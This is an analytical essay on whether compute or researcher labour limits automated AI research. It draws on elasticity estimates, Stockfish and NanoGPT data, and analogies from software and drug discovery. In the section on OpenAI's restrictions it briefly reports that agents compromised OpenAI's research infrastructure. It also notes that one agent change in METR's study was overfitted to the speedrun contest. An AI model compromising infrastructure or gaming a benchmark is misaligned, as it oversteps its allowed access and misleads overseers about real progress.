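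The maximum speeds in the table hold only if labour and compute are about equally scarce at the start, and nobody has shown that they are. A comment on his essay illustrates this problem, which affects both sides, with a world that has today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal person. Someone there could set the starting levels of labour and compute to 1, take $\rho$ to be −0.4 and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only a few times. But real AI companies already progress far more than a few times as fast as Bob would.

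### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu wanted to replace the factory figures with evidence from AI companies. As described earlier, they got an elasticity of 2.58 when they used raw compute as the input and −0.10 when they used near-frontier experiments. Both estimates come from how companies react to prices. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible should satisfy

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

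where $K$ is research compute, $H$ the number of staff, $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of compute. The more strongly a company shifts towards compute when compute gets cheaper, the higher $\sigma$ must be.

The same behaviour can lead to opposite conclusions about $\sigma$, depending on whether we count compute or experiments at the scale of the largest training run. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, and a company with the same staff buys five times as much. If we count compute, the company has responded strongly to the lower price, and $\sigma$ is $\ln 5/\ln 2$, or about 2.3. But suppose its largest training run has also grown fivefold. An experiment of that size now costs 2.5 times as much relative to wages, and the company can run the same number as before. If we count experiments, the price has more than doubled and the company hasn't cut back, so $\sigma$ is zero.

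The two readings differ on whether researchers need experiments of a fixed size or experiments that grow with the frontier. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, yet it changed enormously. This favours the second reading, but that reading relies more heavily on their assumption that every company always had the same ratio of research to training compute.

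The wider standard errors, which allow for doubtful data, give 95% ranges for $\sigma$ of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. The AI Futures Project's median of −0.155 for $\rho$ corresponds to a $\sigma$ of 0.87, which is between the two ranges. This isn't strong evidence against that median, because the data come from only four companies and the true uncertainty is probably larger than these ranges show.

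### The slow corporation

AI forecasters have debated a thought experiment in which three companies have the same total compute, 10 million chip-years, but very different amounts of labour.

| | Workers | Time | Chips | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow company | 800 average researchers and engineers | 1 week | 500 million | about 15 person-years |
| Normal company | 4,000 researchers and engineers | 1 year | 10 million | 4,000 person-years |
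| Automated company | 200,000 AIs as good as the world's best | 50 years | 200,000 | 10 million person-years |

The slow company would presumably achieve far less than the normal one, even with the same compute. Labour must therefore matter a great deal, so the automated company, which has 2,500 times as much labour as the normal one, should achieve far more.

Critics answer that the slow company would fail for irrelevant reasons. It has 625,000 chips per worker, and nobody has developed methods for doing research with so many. It also can't fit a training run of several months into a week. Defenders of the thought experiment ask people to imagine chips that are 50 times as fast, so that the run would fit. To answer the objection about methods, people would also have to imagine a company that had always worked with so little labour and had long since automated its sweeps and analysis. Few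 people have any intuition about how well such a company would do. The automated company would also need time to adapt, but it would have 50 years to do so.

A more serious gap in the argument is that a shortage of labour can greatly slow progress even if abundant labour would add little. With equal weights and a $\rho$ of −0.4, the slow company would make about a sixtieth of the normal company's progress, while the automated company would make only about 5 times the normal company's progress. Someone can therefore agree that the slow company would make very little progress and still believe in a severe compute bottleneck.

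### What researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast as a person. In this scenario, cognitive labour would rise 900-fold while compute kept growing at its recent pace.

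Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said compute was already the bottleneck because there was a backlog of tasks to run. Overall, they thought progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, but their answers differed widely.

| Researcher | Speed-up over the next 3–5 years' worth of progress | Speed-up over 10 years' worth or more | Gain from using smaller experiments where possible |
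|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 2–3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | no estimate | more than from fixing all bugs (1.5–2 times) |
| 3 | no estimate | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5–3.3 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 times | 5–10 times | 15–20% |

The last column covers only the experimental part of a project. It helps explain the disagreement, because the two researchers who gave the highest overall estimates also expected a lot from smaller experiments. Those who doubted that small tests could replace large ones mentioned techniques that fail at small scale. For example, training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-2, even though it works on later models.

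In the equal-weights formula, $\rho$ is about −1 if a 900-fold increase in labour makes research twice as fast, and about −0.07 if it makes research 20 times as fast. The researchers' answers therefore cover nearly the whole disputed range. The interviewers knew all five researchers professionally, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

According to the interviews, coding usually takes most of the time in a small experiment, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Large experiments depend much more on compute, and researchers have usually removed most of the bugs at smaller scales before a large run. If this is still true, coding agents should increase the number of small experiments much more than the number of large ones. A developer's total number of experiments could then rise steeply even while compute limited the number of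 large ones.

### What OpenAI's restrictions revealed

On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tight restrictions. The compute it used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. For a while, the effort of getting jobs to run under the new rules, rather than a shortage of chips, limited this work.

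On 7 August, OpenAI imposed further restrictions on its Astra model alone. In the following week, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, and a 17.2% rise for other models offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that, for every 100 GPUs previously allocated to the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, the number for Astra-class models fell from about 25 to 10, the number for other models rose from about 75 to 87, and the total fell by 2 or 3.

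Most of the GPUs freed from Astra went to other projects within a week, and researchers told OpenAI that they had found other uses for the compute. This suggests that chips were scarce, because if OpenAI had had more GPUs than its researchers could use, the freed ones would have sat idle.

However, the allocation figures show only which projects had the chips, not how valuable their experiments were. If the other teams already had excellent experiments waiting, an extra GPU-hour was worth nearly as much to them as it had been to Astra. If they started mediocre experiments because chips were available, it was worth much less, and compute was a weaker constraint than the figures suggest. Knowing the purpose and results of the replacement experiments would help distinguish the two cases, but OpenAI hasn't published either.

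The restrictions also freed researchers who could no longer work on Astra, so they and their agents could move to other models along with the GPUs. Because labour and compute moved together, the episode provides almost no evidence about whether one can replace the other. It also covers only one week and one kind of training, and the July restrictions had already disrupted that work.

### Better tests

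A cleaner test would vary compute while holding staff constant, or the reverse. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. The theoretical paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes experimental compute as a possible bottleneck but leaves it out of its model for now.

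Cunningham and colleagues consider Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They suggest that developers give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and research compute. Since this would be expensive, developers could instead vary how much the teams use AI agents rather than how many people they have. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

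Doubling labour is probably too small a change for that survey. With equal weights, it speeds up research by 33% if $\rho$ is −1 and by 41% if $\rho$ is 0, and few managers could tell those apart. A hundredfold increase would make the difference obvious, since research would be about 2 times as fast if $\rho$ is −1 and 10 times as fast if it is 0, but no manager has ever seen a team's labour increase that much. Varying agent use avoids this problem, because a developer can give one team 10 or 100 times as much agent time as another, with the same number of chips for experiments, and compare how many validated results they produce.

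## How much progress additional experiments buy

Completing twice as many experiments rarely makes algorithms improve twice as fast. To describe the relationship, AI forecasters have borrowed a formula that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain growth in a whole economy:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\, A^{1-b}\, E^{k}.$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $dA/dt$ is how fast it rises, and $E$ is research effort, such as experiments completed per day. The constant $\theta$ depends only on the units.

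The exponent $k$ measures how much progress speeds up when teams do more research at once. At $k = 1$, twice as many experiments make efficiency rise twice as fast. The exponent is usually below 1 because teams duplicate one another's work or run out of good ideas to test. The exponent $b$ measures how much harder further gains become as efficiency rises. At $b = 0.5$, once efficiency has quadrupled, the same number of experiments produces half the percentage growth it did before.

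Suppose a laboratory's algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and the number of experiments it runs grows just fast enough to maintain that pace. The laboratory then doubles that number once, after which it grows at the old rate. The table shows what happens if $b$ is 0.5.

| | $k = 0.4$ | $k = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of efficiency just after the doubling | 32% higher | 74% higher |
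| One year later | 16% higher | 33% higher |
| Two years later | 9% higher | 17% higher |
| Eventual efficiency, compared with no doubling | 1.7 times | 3.0 times |

The first row follows from $2^k$. The boost from a single jump in experiment throughput then fades because the laboratory uses up its easier ideas sooner. Its rate of progress returns to normal, but it is permanently ahead of where it would have been by a factor of $2^{k/b}$. A lasting acceleration requires faster growth in throughput.

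The ratio $r = k/b$ is known as the returns to research effort. If effort grows by 10% a year and $r$ is 0.8, efficiency eventually grows by about 8% a year.

### Estimates from chess and other software

The best evidence based on test counts comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) obtained daily counts of the tests its developers completed on a shared platform. They converted the program's gains in playing strength into the computing power it would have saved at constant strength, producing 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024.

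The estimates were 0.39 for $k$ and 0.48 for $b$, with standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.07. Doubling the number of tests would therefore make efficiency grow about 1.3 times as fast at first, and eventually leave efficiency about 1.8 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

A simpler method is to divide the annual growth in efficiency (55%) by the annual growth in the number of tests (23%). This gives an $r$ of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. The method works only when both quantities have been growing steadily for a long time, and Stockfish's progress was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions.

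The link between tests and progress was statistically significant (*p* = 0.004), but it may not be entirely causal. If developers run more tests when they have a promising idea, the link partly reflects gains that came from the idea rather than from the extra tests.

Erdil and colleagues also estimated $r$ for four other kinds of software, using the number of people publishing papers as the measure of effort.

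| Field | Median estimate of $r$ | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficient use of data) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic-problem solvers (SAT) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

The ranges are wide because, for each field, they had only one average rate of progress over a period of 4 to 21 years.

### Estimates for AI companies

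Estimates of $r$ for AI companies tend to be close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses 1.25, taken from the work on other software. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate by Ho and Whitfill of about 0.95 for OpenAI.

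This agreement offers limited reassurance, because the estimate of $r$ depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year. If effort still triples each year, $r$ would be $\ln 10/\ln 3$, or about 2.1. Effort may also be growing much faster now. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

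How much a company would speed up progress this year by doubling its experiments depends on $k$, which can't be worked out from $r$ alone, even if $r is known precisely. If $r$ is 1, $k$ and $b$ could both be 0.2, in which case doubling experiments would at first speed up progress by 15%, or both be 1, in which case it would speed up progress by 100%. Estimating $k$ requires data in which effort and efficiency don't simply rise together. In records of research and productivity in the American economy, the two had a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data contained about as much information on the separate exponents as 3 independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that their measure of research effort had no effect on productivity.

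A developer whose number of experiments and efficiency both rise smoothly will have the same problem. It would learn more from abrupt changes, such as the restrictions that disrupted OpenAI's training work in July and August 2026, if it could measure efficiency often enough to see the effect.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the formula to METR's time horizon, with experimental compute as the only form of effort. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. They find that if compute for training and experiments grew half as fast, the horizon would also grow half as fast. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, agents would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast assumes that extra labour cannot replace compute, which rules out progress driven by automated researchers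 alone. When they include human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but this still leaves out AI labour.

### Choosing better experiments

A laboratory can also get more progress from the same number of experiments by choosing them better and learning more from each result. This ability is called research taste, and the AI Futures Project models it separately from experiment throughput.

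One of the model's main parameters is how much more value the top researcher at a company gets from each experiment than the median researcher. In discussions of the model, this ratio is about 3.7, with the top researcher about three standard deviations above the median. At that ratio, 100 experiments chosen by the top researcher are worth as much as 370 chosen by the median one. Hiring or training someone with excellent taste in experiments could then do more for progress than tripling the number of experiments.

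The model also extends this pattern to AI systems with better taste than any person. Another three standard deviations of taste would raise the multiplier to about 14, and three more to about 50. The model includes an upper limit on taste, so the multiplier eventually grows more slowly than this pattern implies. Nobody has observed researchers with taste this good, and the only direct support for the pattern within the human range is a survey with 12 respondents.

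In the model, better taste speeds up AI research, which produces AI with still better taste, but ideas also become harder to find. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, so progress slows down. Better taste alone makes research accelerate in 38% of simulations, where each doubling takes less time than the one before.

There isn't much evidence on how good AI systems' taste is now. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, AI models choose the better of two research proposals. The best model, Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, while others did no better than guessing. Anthropic estimates that experienced AI safety researchers would score 77%. But the correct answers are other researchers' opinions, so a model with unusual but excellent judgement would score low. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a benchmark based on how quickly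 papers gain citations, which also depends on fashion and on who wrote them. A developer could test taste more directly by having researchers and agents predict the results of planned experiments, then comparing the predictions with what happened.

Quantity can't always make up for poor quality. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives the example of a race, in which no number of slower runners could replace a sprinter. Whether many ordinary experiments can replace a few excellent ones depends on how much better the best ideas are than the rest.

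### How unequal ideas are

Suppose a team tests many ideas and can use only the best one, as when it chooses the architecture for its next model. Very good ideas are hardly better than good ones if the gains follow a normal distribution, but a few ideas are far better than the rest if the gains follow a power law. In a power law with tail index $\alpha$, the share of ideas with a gain above $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. With an index of 2, doubling $x$ cuts that share to a quarter.

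| Ideas tested | Expected best, normal (standard deviations above average) | Expected best, power law with index 2 (multiples of the smallest gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 177 |

Going from 100 ideas to 1,000 multiplies the expected value of the best idea by about 1.3 under the normal distribution and about 3.2 under the power law. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by only about 1.2 under the normal distribution, but by about 3.2 again under the power law. Running a very large number of experiments is therefore much more useful if ideas are very unequal in value.

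The difference is smaller if a team can combine its gains, because testing ten times as many ideas from the same distribution then gives ten times the total gain on average in both cases. But the total depends more on luck with a power law, where the top 1% of ideas account for about 10% of the gain at an index of 2 and almost half at an index of 1.2. The table is also based on the assumption that new ideas are as good as the old ones. Researchers usually test their most promising ideas first, so the extra ones will probably be worse.

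Nobody seems to have measured the distribution of gains inside a leading AI company. Public evidence suggests it depends on the kind of research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, no record between early 2025 and April 2026 cut training time by more than 8%. Over longer periods, however, single ideas such as the neural network in Stockfish and the Transformer in language models have made a great difference.

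### Many small tests or a few large ones

The distribution of gains also affects how large each test should be. In 2020 Azevedo and colleagues analysed this choice for companies that test changes to online products, using data from Microsoft's Bing search engine. Such a company has a limited number of users, so it can either test a few ideas on large groups, which reveals even small gains, or test many ideas on small groups, which reveals only large ones.

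A rough calculation shows why the tail index matters. A test on $n$ users can detect only gains above some threshold $x$, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The share of ideas that pass is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, and a typical idea that passes brings a gain of about $x$. For small tests, the expected gain per test is therefore proportional to

$$x^{1-\alpha} \propto n^{(\alpha-1)/2}.$$

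Suppose the company divides its users among four times as many tests. With a tail index of 2, each test yields half as much gain, so the total doubles. With an index of 3, the total stays the same. With an index of 4, each test yields an eighth as much, so the total halves. Azevedo and colleagues found that Bing's ideas were unequal enough in value for the company to benefit from testing more of them, even with fewer users per test.

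Running thousands of small experiments is reasonable for an AI developer if the experiments are small because they use fewer random seeds, since the main drawback is more noise. It is riskier if they use small models, because the results may not apply to larger ones. Bing's tests are like the first case, since testing on fewer users gives a noisier estimate of the same effect.

### What a 1% gain costs people

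METR estimated how much human work goes into each gain in the NanoGPT speedrun. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which took them about 142 hours and improved training time by a combined 9.8%. It then had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions. The model's estimates for the six known records were too low, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58. By this estimate, each 1% gain since early 2025 took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

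This cost stayed surprisingly stable while training time fell by more than half, which implies that $b$ was close to zero. METR doubts that $b$ would stay near zero over a wider range. The AI's estimates also matched the contributors' own only weakly, so they might not reflect a gradual rise in difficulty.

The 16-hour estimate leaves out a lot of thinking time. One contributor had spent about 500 hours over a year considering ideas and discussing them with others. That adds about 28 hours to each of their 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. The estimate also excludes the work of outside researchers whose ideas the contributors borrowed.

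A 1% gain took around 2 hours when it came from an existing technique and about eight times as long when it came from a new invention. In an earlier analysis of the first 77 records, METR found that training had become 31 times as fast. Techniques taken directly from elsewhere accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations for 3.0 and inventions for 1.6. A laboratory that is catching up with published research can therefore make far more progress with each experiment than one that already uses the best known methods.

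Both contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One tried about 30 ideas over three days at Christmas and found one that worked, which made training 3.1% faster. One said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute, and each had spent only about $3,000–4,000 on compute across all their records.

### What agents achieved on the same task

METR then gave six AI models the speedrun code as it stood in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each model worked as an autonomous agent with 32 GPUs, a budget of up to $10,000 and five days. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

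GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains were noise and vanished when METR reran their code. The gains from the other four models held up, at least in part. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, each equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

To compare agents with people, METR calculated an expenditure horizon, the budget at which both would achieve the same gain. Agents give better value only below it. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures are sensitive to the estimated cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if a 1% gain cost people $1,000 instead of $2,500, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000.

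The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 good enough to merge. These accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the data loading. One rejected change froze part of the network when the loss was almost at its target, which worked only because the agent had fitted it so closely to this contest. Most of the agents' exploration was hyperparameter tuning, which the maintainer thought would be less useful for other models.

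METR had expected agents to make quick gains and then stall. It compares an agent to an apple picker who can reach only the lower branches, because the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found most of them, more experiments produce very little progress, even if the agent was cheaper than a person at first. That changes only when the agent becomes more capable or someone gives it better ideas.

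METR thinks its setup made the agents run experiments inefficiently, so the same gains could probably cost less. The starting code already included other agents' improvements, which left fewer easy gains. Because the agents worked alone, the study doesn't measure how much they could help a researcher who chose the ideas.

### Trials and accepted gains

Readers can roughly calculate the progress per trial from a log that gives both the number of trials and the accepted gains. For example, Karpathy's agent found changes that reduced his language model's training time by about 11%, and he reported that they also worked on a larger version. The table compares this result with two examples from METR's study.

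| | Trials | Changes kept | Total gain | Gain per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's agent | about 700 | about 20 | about 11% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5 on NanoGPT | about 650 | 5 | about 1% | 0.15% |
| Speedrun contributor at Christmas | about 30 | 1 | 3.1% | 10% |

The gain per trial varied by a factor of more than 60, partly because the definition of a trial differed. The contributor counted ideas, each of which may have needed several runs, while many of GPT-5.5's trials were small variations on the same few settings. The starting points also differed. People had been optimising the NanoGPT code for almost two years before GPT-5.5 received it, so the easy gains were probably gone, whereas Karpathy's agent may have had more left to find.

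A developer's gain per experiment could therefore fall because its agents are running pointless variations or because the code is already very good. To tell these apart, the developer could give people and agents the same starting code, as METR did, or test new agents on an old version of the code. The second approach works only if the agents can't recall the later improvements. When METR started agents from a much older record, some recalled techniques from later ones.

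### Gains that small experiments miss

Some of the most valuable ideas look unimpressive in small experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) found that much of the past improvement in pre-training came from ideas that help more at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues report its estimate that efficiency has risen by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for frontier models. Over five years, these rates would compound to improvements of about 8 times and 98 times.

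The earlier comparison between the Transformer and the older LSTM shows how a small experiment could miss such an idea. The Transformer's advantage grew by a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase in compute. If the same trend held at smaller scales, the advantage would disappear at around $10^{13}$ FLOP. A team that ran all its experiments at that size could test thousands of ideas and see no reason to prefer the Transformer.

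More small experiments would not solve this problem, and a noise check would not reveal it, because the team would correctly find no difference at that size, perhaps with high statistical confidence.

Cunningham and colleagues use two simple formulas to show how much this could matter. Usually, forecasters assume that an AI system's capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, $C = A \times T$. In an extreme alternative,

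$$C = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to take advantage of them. If $A$ and $T$ are both 100, capability is 10,000 under either formula. Raising $A$ to 1,000 increases capability tenfold under the usual formula but has no effect under the alternative until the laboratory also gets more training compute. In that case, even a huge number of successful experiments would produce no better models for a while.

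The truth is probably less extreme. Researchers may have found so many ideas that work best at large scales because they expected compute to keep growing and looked for ideas that would use the growth. With a fixed amount of compute, they might look for other kinds of improvement. Small experiments can also lead to methods that work on large models. Muon, for example, began as an entry in the NanoGPT speedrun before the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it.

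A team can look for ideas like the Transformer by testing each idea at several model sizes and checking whether its advantage grows with size. This uses more compute per idea, so the team completes fewer experiments, but it is less likely to discard an idea that helps only larger models.

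## Cases in which activity rose and outcomes were also measured

AI developers don't appear to have published counts of their experiments together with the resulting progress. But researchers have measured both activity and outcomes in related work, including software development, drug discovery, short AI research tasks and the search for security flaws. Activity usually rose much faster than outcomes. The reasons varied, and some apply to frontier AI research better than others.

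### From lines of code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier. Many developers who appeared not to be using AI at the time were using it privately, so comparing adopters with them would have been misleading.

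The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete tasks without supervision. A repository holds the code for one project. A commit is a saved set of related changes, a pull request is a proposal to change a project, and a release is a version published for others to use. The table shows how much each quantity had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

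| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the 180% includes commits by autonomous agents, which can't publish releases. Without those commits, the rise was about 145%. The last column also adds up separate estimates from developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and developers who adopted agents later.

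Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two tools without AI. Commits showed no lasting rise among developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro and rose 23% among those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, compared with 109% for interactive agents.

The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing releases. They model each stage with the kind of production function that Kwa used for code. If human effort stays the same, growth by a factor of $G$ at one stage becomes growth at the next stage of

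$$G_{\text{next}} = \left[\theta\, G^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the weight of the previous stage's output, and $\rho$ depends on the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ as in Kwa's formula. Setting $\theta$ to 0.75 and $\sigma$ to 0.25 best fits the autocomplete figures and makes $\rho$ equal to −3. With 228% more code, the formula gives 54% more files, 30% more commits and, after two further stages, 9% more releases. Even with unlimited code, releases would rise by less than 10%.

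Interactive agents raised releases by about twice that limit, probably because they also help with later stages. The bottleneck can therefore move as tools improve. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and its elasticity of 0.25 describes ordinary software work, so there is no reason to expect the same value in AI research.

Monthly releases of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. As a measure of use, the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new apps on Google's app store were also flat.

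The extra apps may be worse than earlier ones, or people may have too little time and attention to discover them. The data can't distinguish these explanations. The second is less relevant to AI research because a better training recipe doesn't need to attract users, although good ideas still compete for large-scale tests and a place in the next main training run.

The study suggests that counts from the start of a production chain need particular caution. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code is measured in lines, which rose more than any other quantity in the study. The number of releases is also an imperfect outcome, because each release could contain more or better software than before. The study has little direct evidence on quality and doesn't cover software that companies build only for themselves, which includes most research code at AI developers.

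### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

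AI probably caused only part of this rise. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of 1.14 and 1.18 times, and neither is significant at the 5% level. These two methods may understate a gain that grows as people use the tools more.

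There was little sign that developers split their work into smaller pieces, as a public target can tempt people to do. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and developers produced more new features and bug fixes as well as more routine maintenance.

The simplest measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change stayed about the same. The researchers consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They had no data on defects, outages or how easy the code would be to maintain, and couldn't measure what the additional code was worth to the company.

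Meanwhile, the company changed how it checked code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The merge rate in 2026 therefore reflects a different standard from the merge rate in 2024. An AI developer would face the same problem if it let agents decide which experimental results were valid, because its validated yield could stay constant while the check became easier to pass.

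The records also include the time from first commit to completion, which is close to cycle time. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took 22% longer by this measure than other pull requests of similar size by the same person in the same month. Throughput doubled, but the average time from start to finish rose across the organisation as reviewers struggled to keep up.

Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. AI researchers work with both new and old code, because they write new scripts for many experiments but run them on infrastructure that may be years old.

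Review may be under similar pressure at AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. The share of pull requests with a human review was typically 8.1 percentage points lower when there was evidence of AI use. Weighting the data by contributor removes this gap, so a few very active people may account for it. Companies may also treat public code differently from the code they use to train their main models.

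It is unclear how much software output would rise with better models. Demirer and colleagues found that commits by early users of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. But they couldn't separate the effect of new models from that of growing AI use, and a made-up release date showed as large an effect as the real ones. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used pull requests merged within seven days as its measure and found no gain from model upgrades.

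### Faster screening and more expensive drugs

Drug companies usually screen many molecules with cheap laboratory tests, try some of the best in animals, and then test a few in patients. In the 1980s and 1990s, the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold. From the mid-1990s, the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein fell tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010.

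Scannell and Bosley (2016) propose in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that the tests became less informative as they became faster. In their model, each molecule has a score on a laboratory test and a true value in patients. Both are normally distributed, and their correlation is the test's predictive validity. A company that screens more molecules can be more selective, for example by taking the best one in 100,000 instead of the best in 10,000.

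Assuming that 1% of molecules would work in patients, the table shows the model's estimate of the chance that a selected molecule is one of them.

| Molecules screened for each one selected | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6% | 35% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 7% | 46% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 9% | 57% | 79% |

With a correlation of 0.5 and 10,000 molecules per selection, the company succeeds 35% of the time. Screening ten times as many molecules raises the success rate to 46%, while raising the correlation to 0.6 instead raises it to 52%. If the correlation is only 0.2, even a hundredfold increase in screening makes little difference. More generally, Scannell and Bosley found that when good molecules are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or hundredfold change in the number screened.

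Repeated screening doesn't easily make up for poor tests. In one example, a tenth of all molecules would work, and a tenth would pass any given test. Using a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome requires screening 14 molecules for each success. Using three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and with each of the others, requires screening 70.

Many people in the industry would consider a difference of 0.1 small or impossible to measure, but the number of molecules screened is easy to count and report to managers. A company could therefore treat faster screening as progress without noticing that its choices had become worse.

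Scannell and Bosley suggest that predictive validity fell partly because good tests led to effective treatments, after which researchers moved on to diseases that had only poor tests. This would fit the history of drug discovery, since some of its most productive years came when researchers tested few drugs but observed their effects directly in patients. But nobody has measured how predictive validity changed over those decades, so this remains a hypothesis.

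There are several other possible explanations for the rising cost of drugs:

- Researchers may have found the easiest drugs first. Scannell and Bosley are sceptical, because people rarely specify what made those drugs easy to find and may underestimate how difficult the work was.
- New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of existing ones, which makes a commercially useful discovery rarer. Stricter regulation would have a similar effect.
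- Much of the underlying research may be unreliable. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that 75–90% of preclinical results from high-profile journals can't be reproduced.
- Early screening is cheap compared with later tests, and failed drugs account for most of the total cost. Faster screening might therefore have saved little money even if the tests had stayed equally good, although this doesn't explain why costs rose.

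These explanations are compatible. Drug approvals seem to have picked up from about 2012. Scannell and Bosley attribute this to better predictive tests for some cancers and rare diseases, which is consistent with their theory but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

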